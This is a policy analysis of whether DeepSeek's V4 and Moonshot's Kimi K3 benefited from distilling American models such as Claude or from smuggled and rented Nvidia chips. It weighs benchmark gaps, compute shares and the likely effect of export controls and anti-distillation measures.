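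DeepSeek says R1's fine-tuning began with "thousands" of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. Mahmood cites the R1 paper when he estimates that DeepSeek's researchers probably used a few accounts to create "a few thousand data samples". The numbers match, but DeepSeek did not write that those examples came from OpenAI. R1-Zero had reached 77.9% without any such examples. DeepSeek said it added them because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

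R1-Zero is therefore strong evidence that DeepSeek could produce reasoning ability by its own methods. But the training data for its base model, V3, included web pages with many answers from American models, and reinforcement learning may have built on patterns V3 learned from them.

For V4, DeepSeek enlarged V3's training data and filtered out web content that looked mass-produced by machines. DeepSeek filtered the data to avoid "model collapse", the decline in quality that can occur when models learn from too much machine-written text. The filter would have removed some American models' answers, but probably not well-written ones that people had posted individually.

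DeepSeek discloses less about the data it added later. Partway through training, it added "agentic data" (examples of a model carrying out tasks in many steps) to improve V4's coding, but it doesn't say who or what produced it. It then fine-tuned separate specialist models on "high-quality, domain-specific data", again without giving a source. Lambert says distillation matters most at these stages. DeepSeek doesn't say whether any of this data came from Claude.

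DeepSeek discloses that it used more than ten of its own specialist models to train the final model. It credits V4's improvement to better architecture, data and training methods, and supports this with tests of the base models before fine-tuning. V3.2 in the table is a later version of V3.

| | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights used per token | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
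| MMLU-Pro (questions in many academic subjects) | 65.5 | 68.3 | 73.5 |
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 62.8 | 69.5 | 76.8 |
| BigCodeBench (more practical programming tasks) | 63.9 | 56.8 | 59.2 |

V4-Flash beats V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's tests while using about a third as many active weights. V4-Pro's largest gains are in factual knowledge, and these are hard to attribute to 150,000 exchanges about reasoning, grading and political questions. V4-Pro also has far more room to store facts than V3.2 and was trained on more text. The coding results are mixed, and both versions of V4 score below V3.2 on BigCodeBench.

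DeepSeek ran these tests itself. It also changed the architecture, data and training methods at the same time, so we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed. The new data could include text from American models.

Some of V4's advances clearly did not come from distillation. When V4-Pro processes a million tokens of text, it needs 27% of the computation per token that V3.2 needs, and 10% of the memory for keeping track of earlier text. These savings come from a new design for attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones. Claude's customers see its replies but not its internal design, so DeepSeek could not have copied such a design from those replies.

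### What Anthropic could not count

Anthropic's total leaves out any accounts it missed, any conversations DeepSeek bought from resellers, and answers from other American companies' models. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's service. David Sacks, the White House adviser who defends chip sales to China, said after R1's release that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Neither claim includes a figure that could be added to Anthropic's total.

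In September, Anthropic reported a larger count, attributing 12.1 million exchanges over 14 days in July to DeepSeek. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, that would be 121 to 303 billion tokens. This is under 1% of the text in V4-Pro's main training but 6 to 15 times the size of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set, so a campaign of that size could make a real difference to a model.

The collection behind the July figures could not have contributed to V4, which DeepSeek released in April. If DeepSeek had collected replies at a similar rate before April without Anthropic noticing, Lambert would be wrong to call the effect "negligible", but no public evidence shows that it did. The July figures are a reason to expect distillation to contribute more to DeepSeek's later models, especially if the company was by then collecting Claude's actual reasoning, as Anthropic alleges.

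### Signs of distillation in a finished model

If account records are incomplete, the published model might still show traces of distillation. The best-known trace is that V3 often identified itself as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Mahmood treats this as a sign of distillation on a substantial scale, but it is weaker evidence than that, because V3 learned from web pages, and many web pages include text in which ChatGPT introduces itself.

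Lambert thinks some Chinese models call themselves Claude because of distillation. During fine-tuning, a model learns to predict the next token, so it picks up groups of words that appear regularly in its teacher's output. He believes the laboratories got around Claude's normal restrictions to obtain its reasoning, and that without this reasoning the models would probably not have learned to call themselves Claude. If he is right, the wrong name shows that a model was trained on Claude's output, but not how much the training improved it.

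In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made the wrong-name test measurable by using adversarial prompts to make models contradict what their developers had said about the models' identity. They separately compared the models' answers with those of a GPT model. V3 was among the three models with the most contradictions about identity. Neither test can distinguish replies that a laboratory collected through disguised accounts from replies it found on the web.

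The method that identified V4's chips does not help measure how much DeepSeek gained from Claude's answers, because training on Claude's text does not change a model's starting values. Methods that look for inherited weights do not help either, because DeepSeek never had Claude's weights.

More convincing evidence would have to come from the companies. Anthropic could compare its records of the disputed exchanges with V4's behaviour and publish the result, for example by testing whether V4 reproduces unusual phrases from Claude's replies. DeepSeek could disclose the sources of its fine-tuning data. To measure the gain, DeepSeek would also have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the American models' answers and one without.

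### Expert opinion and the case of Kimi K3

By the summer, several specialists had concluded that Washington was overstating how much distillation mattered. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) calls data from leading models a "fantastic" way to get a model started on reasoning with relatively few examples, but "far from being the primary driver" of Chinese progress. He doubts that losing this data would greatly hamper Chinese labs.

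Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a "temporary setback" for labs that rely on distillation, with Chinese data suppliers eventually filling the gap. It also predicts that independent labs, a group that includes DeepSeek, will suffer more than large technology companies, which have plenty of data from their own products.

The debate sharpened in July, when Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that AI researchers called the government's accusations "political" and "reckless". They objected that officials had offered no justification, and that learning from a model's output is not intellectual property theft because such output is not copyrighted. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, wrote that Fable had gone public on 1 July and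 K3 had launched on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot had trained a new frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS".

Xian had an obvious interest in the matter, but Lambert, who did not, also concluded from the timeline that Fable probably had no impact on K3 as a teacher. Two weeks is far too short to train a model with 2.8 trillion weights. It might be long enough for a last round of fine-tuning on Fable's answers, but Lambert points out that collecting them is only the start. A laboratory must then filter them, generate more examples and do extensive reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, the model has to produce its own answers, which takes most of the computing power. Lambert also thinks Fable is too expensive to use as a grader throughout.

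Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes K3's design as essentially a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-weight model that Moonshot published in 2025. He identifies one new component, which Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra also uses.

K3 beat Fable on a coding leaderboard run by Arena, a company that ranks AI models. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that K3 challenged the perception that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones. This argument is weaker than the one about timing, because a distilled model can surpass the model it learned from. Lambert gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which for a time was ahead of the larger Claude Opus. He believes this was partly because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet well from Opus.

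Some ruled out Fable, but the AI commentator thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, considers distillation from Claude "clearly part of the story, likely largely from Fable", though "nothing close to the whole story". K3's preliminary score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, was in line with the trend for Chinese models, and in practical use the model seemed about as good as its size would suggest. On this view, Moonshot probably used Claude's answers, but they need not be the main reason for K3's quality.

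The timing argument applies to Fable, which was new, but not to the older Claude models. Anthropic later reported that Moonshot had made over 23 million exchanges between May and July, mainly with Opus. Moonshot could have used many of those to train K3 before releasing it.

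## Does evasion show that the controls work or that they fail?

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the model might still "reflect the power of U.S. technology", and mentioned both distillation and smuggled Nvidia chips. People argue about DeepSeek in the same way. Supporters of the controls say Chinese companies smuggle chips and copy American models because the controls hurt them. Critics reply that if DeepSeek got thousands of Blackwells anyway, the controls are letting chips through.

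### Why evasion alone cannot settle it

Smuggling happens when buyers want chips they cannot get legally and some sellers can evade the rules. Both conditions hold whether the controls stop nine shipments in ten or only one.

Suppose someone thinks the controls are equally likely to be strong or weak, and expects to see smuggling with a probability of 95% if they are strong and 90% if they are weak. After learning of smuggling, that person should put the probability that the controls are strong at

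$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.5}{0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.90 \times 0.5} \approx 0.51$$

The news has changed them by one percentage point. A lack of smuggling would also be ambiguous, because it could mean that nobody can evade the controls or that nobody needs to.

The amount of smuggling is more informative, but only when compared with what Chinese companies would have bought in a free market. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled. On that estimate, the controls stopped about a third of the trade if Chinese companies would otherwise have bought a million, and 93% if they would have bought ten million.

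The two sides also tend to make different comparisons. Call the present gap between American and Chinese models $G$, the gap under free sales $G_{\text{free}}$, and the gap if nobody could evade the controls $G_{\text{sealed}}$. Then

$$\text{effect of the controls} = G - G_{\text{free}}, \qquad \text{cost of evasion} = G_{\text{sealed}} - G$$

If the three gaps were seven, three and twelve months, the controls would have added four months to the American lead and evasion would have taken away five. Supporters could cite the four months and critics the five, and both would be right. But researchers can measure only $G$, and people disagree about whether the controls lengthen or shorten the lead. David Sacks and Jensen Huang argue that free sales would hold China back in the long run by weakening Huawei.

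*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) addresses a similar problem, whether China would catch up if American companies slowed down. It divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States, which includes smuggled chips and distillation. If Washington closed every route to American technology, a seven-month gap would hardly change if Chinese capability were mostly homegrown, but could widen quickly if it depended on that technology.

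### What each view predicts

The two views do differ on what should happen over time.

| | If the controls bite | If they leak too much to matter |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between models | Persists, and widens as the rules tighten | Narrows despite the rules |
| Computing power | Chinese laboratories run short | They get roughly what they can pay for |
| Closing one route | Delays models and ends projects | Sends the traffic to another route |
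| Chinese chips | Replace Nvidia's slowly and less well | Replace Nvidia's before a shortage hurts |

### How far behind are the Chinese models?

V4's release led to estimates from two government bodies, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre (CAISI, 2026) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), written in July, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* give estimates for later models.

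| Chinese model | Date | Months behind | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro | April 2026 | about 8 | CAISI: nine tests in five fields |
| V4-Pro | April 2026 | 5 | AISI: 70 narrow hacking tasks |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 | Epoch Capabilities Index, preliminary score |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 | Artificial Analysis index |
| Zhipu's GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6–7 | Barry: Epoch AI's index for hacking |

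All of these look backwards: they show how long ago American models reached the level of the Chinese one.

CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model with ability $\theta$ solves a task of difficulty $\delta$ with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}$$

and CAISI looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. V4-Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier. GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 460 points higher on CAISI's scale, where 200 points triple the odds of success. On a task that V4-Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

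According to CAISI, DeepSeek's own results make V4-Pro look only about two months behind, though DeepSeek wrote that the gap was three to six months. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a well-known public science test, V4-Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4-Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers cannot train for questions they have never seen, which is a good reason to trust the private tests more. CAISI is not neutral, because it belongs to the same department as the export control bureau, but it chose its tests before seeing the results.

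The two figures for K3 differ for a similar reason. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* notes that agent tasks and short coding problems, which are among K3's strengths, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. The Epoch index also accounts for how hard each test is. thezvi put K3 at least four months behind and guessed six. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly worse at hacking than the newest American models.

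The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a performance gap of only 2.7%. This does not contradict the other estimates, because a small difference in scores can still take months to close.

The gap also depends on when someone measures it. K3's score in July matched the American level of early February. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record in November, by which time K3 was about nine months behind. Newer Chinese models may have been closer. Measuring forward from an American model also gives a longer gap. On the trend in July, Chinese models would not match Claude Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it in April 2026.

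The lag in months also depends on how fast models are improving. Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, had trailed closed models by an average of four months and 8 points since January. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. American models had evidently been improving faster than that, so a shorter lag did not mean a smaller difference in ability.

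None of this shows the clear trend that either view predicts. Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven, in Epoch AI's data up to December 2025. In AISI's hacking tests, the gap narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025 to four or five in the spring, while Barry's different method puts it at six or seven in the autumn. The gap has lasted through four years of controls, which counts against the view that the controls do nothing, but it has not widened much as the rules tightened.

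### How much computing power does China have?

The gap in computing power between the United States and China is much larger than the gap between their models. The United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Bogaart and colleagues. If that 10% excludes all smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates make up a third of China's total, China's share would be about 15%, still about a fifth of the American share.

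Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would raise it further, by an unknown amount. They clearly matter to some laboratories. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) summarises reporting by The Information that Moonshot got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, and that this access was vital in training K3.

Chinese companies themselves report a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said China was six to 18 months behind the US in AI and blamed limited computing power rather than a lack of talent, according to Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*. A founder may prefer that explanation to one that faults his staff, but DeepSeek had said something similar when it released V4. *The Week the Race Happened* quotes the company blaming a lack of high-end computing power for V4-Pro's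 "very limited" throughput. DeepSeek expected to cut the model's price sharply once Huawei shipped its Ascend 950 systems in quantity.

That shortage concerned running V4 for customers, which takes far more chips as a model becomes popular. The controls may therefore limit how widely China can use AI more than how good its best model is. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington research institute, appears to share this view. In July he wrote that China had caught up in frontier AI, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* He also argued that the controls had slowed the expansion of Chinese AI without stopping its development, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*.

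By November, training also showed signs of delay. Tencent said its next model would be late. In EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), the analyst Wei Sun attributed slower Chinese development to the American rules.

But the shortage has other causes besides the controls. According to Stanford figures in The Next Web, private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, so Chinese companies might have bought fewer chips than American ones even in a free market. Beijing is also keeping chips out. The roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong have about as much raw computing power as all the chips in Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling.

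### How much demand do Chinese chips meet?

Chinese makers held 41% of China's market for AI server chips in 2025, up from under 5% a few years earlier. Mills takes this as a sign that the controls have sped up China's chip industry instead of suppressing it. The figure overstates Chinese independence, though, because it leaves out chips that buyers wanted but could not get. If buyers had wanted 50% more chips than they got, Chinese makers would have met only 27% of demand.

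It also counts units, and a Huawei chip usually does less work than a Blackwell. *The Week the Race Happened* adds that Nvidia still dominates the main phase of training, while Chinese chips do better at running finished models. Parekh says Nvidia's chips will deliver more than 25 times as much AI computing power as Huawei's this year. That ratio compares Nvidia's worldwide output with Huawei's, not their sales in China, so it shows how little Huawei could supply if China lost Nvidia entirely.

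### What happens when a route closes

Closing a route is the closest thing to an experiment on the controls, because it shows whether a laboratory loses anything or just finds another route. So far, Chinese companies have often found another. When the United States cracked down on smuggling about a year ago, remote access became more popular, according to Parekh. When Anthropic and OpenAI began blocking distillers more aggressively in September, many Chinese developers switched to Google's models, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*.

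The November rule on remote access is a harder test of the controls because fewer ways around them remain. It requires licences for data centres in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil that host advanced chips for Chinese users, and gives existing sites 90 days to get one. Moonshot has already dropped a planned $150 million deal for Blackwells in Indonesia.

In internal discussions in October, DeepSeek's researchers reportedly put the gap with American models at three to six months and thought it could grow to nine if the distillation route closed completely. By that estimate, distillation keeps Chinese laboratories three to six months closer to American ones than they would otherwise be. Few estimates exist of what would happen without one of the routes, and this one comes from people with reason to know, but it reached the public third-hand and concerns future models more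 than V4.

### Two explanations for one model

If true, both February claims weaken V4 as evidence that China can innovate around the controls. If DeepSeek trained V4 on Blackwells, the model does not show what a laboratory can do without them. If DeepSeek distilled Claude to train V4, some of the innovation was Anthropic's. Anyone who wants to discount V4 therefore has a reason to welcome both claims.

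However, the two claims compete as explanations of why V4 is good, so an advocate cannot credit both the chips and distillation with most of its progress. Suppose that DeepSeek would have needed six more months to reach the same quality without Blackwells or answers from American models. If the chips saved four of those months, the answers can have saved only two.

The sum is less simple if each helps the other. Claude's grades, for instance, are more useful to a laboratory with enough chips for a long run of reinforcement learning. In this invented example, the delays might look like this:

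| | Without American answers | With American answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Without Blackwells** | 6 months late | 5 months late |
| **With Blackwells** | 3 months late | On time |

The chips alone save three months and the answers alone save one, but together they save six, two of which come from combining them. Taking away the chips sets DeepSeek back five months and taking away the answers sets it back three. These add up to eight rather than six because both figures include the two months from the combination.

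Nobody knows the real numbers, but the time saved by the chips can be roughly estimated. V4-Pro's main training phase would have taken a little over five months on V3's cluster, and about two on the number of Blackwells that Will DePue considers most likely. The Blackwells would therefore have saved about three months, or less if DeepSeek could have used more Hopper chips. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic counted in February probably saved much less. DeepSeek's own engineering also deserves some of the credit.

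Before November, someone who thought DeepSeek had only older chips might have taken V4's quality as a sign that it had copied American models heavily. DePue's analysis weakens that inference, because Blackwells explain some of the quality. Anthropic's account records are as strong evidence as before, because they don't depend on how good V4 was.

Two of Chris McGuire's arguments are in tension. He used the Blackwell claim to oppose H200 sales, but according to the Council on Foreign Relations, he has also said that distillation lets companies "back out a significant percentage of the AI training process" at effectively no cost. The more of the process a company can skip, the fewer chips it needs and the less a chip ban hurts it. He can hold both positions if the rest of the process still takes a great many chips, though in that case distillation is not free.

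### What follows for policy

If only the Blackwell claim is true and smugglers supplied the chips, the weakness lies in enforcement. Washington would get more from inspections and location tracking than from a law against distillation. Mills reports that Nvidia now requires regional buyers who want to become its official cloud partners to enrol in software that tracks where their chips are, although enrolment does not automatically share the locations with Nvidia or the US government.

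If the distillation claim is true and the Blackwell claim is false, tighter chip rules would not have addressed the cause of DeepSeek's progress. The fingerprint makes this unlikely for V4, but it remains a real possibility for Alibaba and Zhipu, which Anthropic also accuses of distillation and whose recent models match Hopper chips. For those companies, better account checks might matter more than another restriction on Blackwells.

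If both are true, the value of closing one route depends on whether the other is still open. In the example above, blocking the Blackwells delays DeepSeek by five months, and blocking the answers as well adds only one more month. A government with limited time should then start with the route that takes less effort to close for each month of delay. tilmanr and Schaeffer give distillation particular attention because they think its influence is plausibly large and it is relatively fixable. The switch to Gemini suggests that it is fixable only if all the leading American companies act together.

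If DeepSeek rented its Blackwells lawfully abroad, it did not evade any chip control. V4 would then be evidence that the rules allowed remote access, but not of how well officials enforced them.

Washington can also cut off access to a lawfully rented chip by changing the rules for the data centre, as Moonshot has found, whereas a smuggled chip keeps working in China for years. But laboratories that lose access become customers for Huawei.
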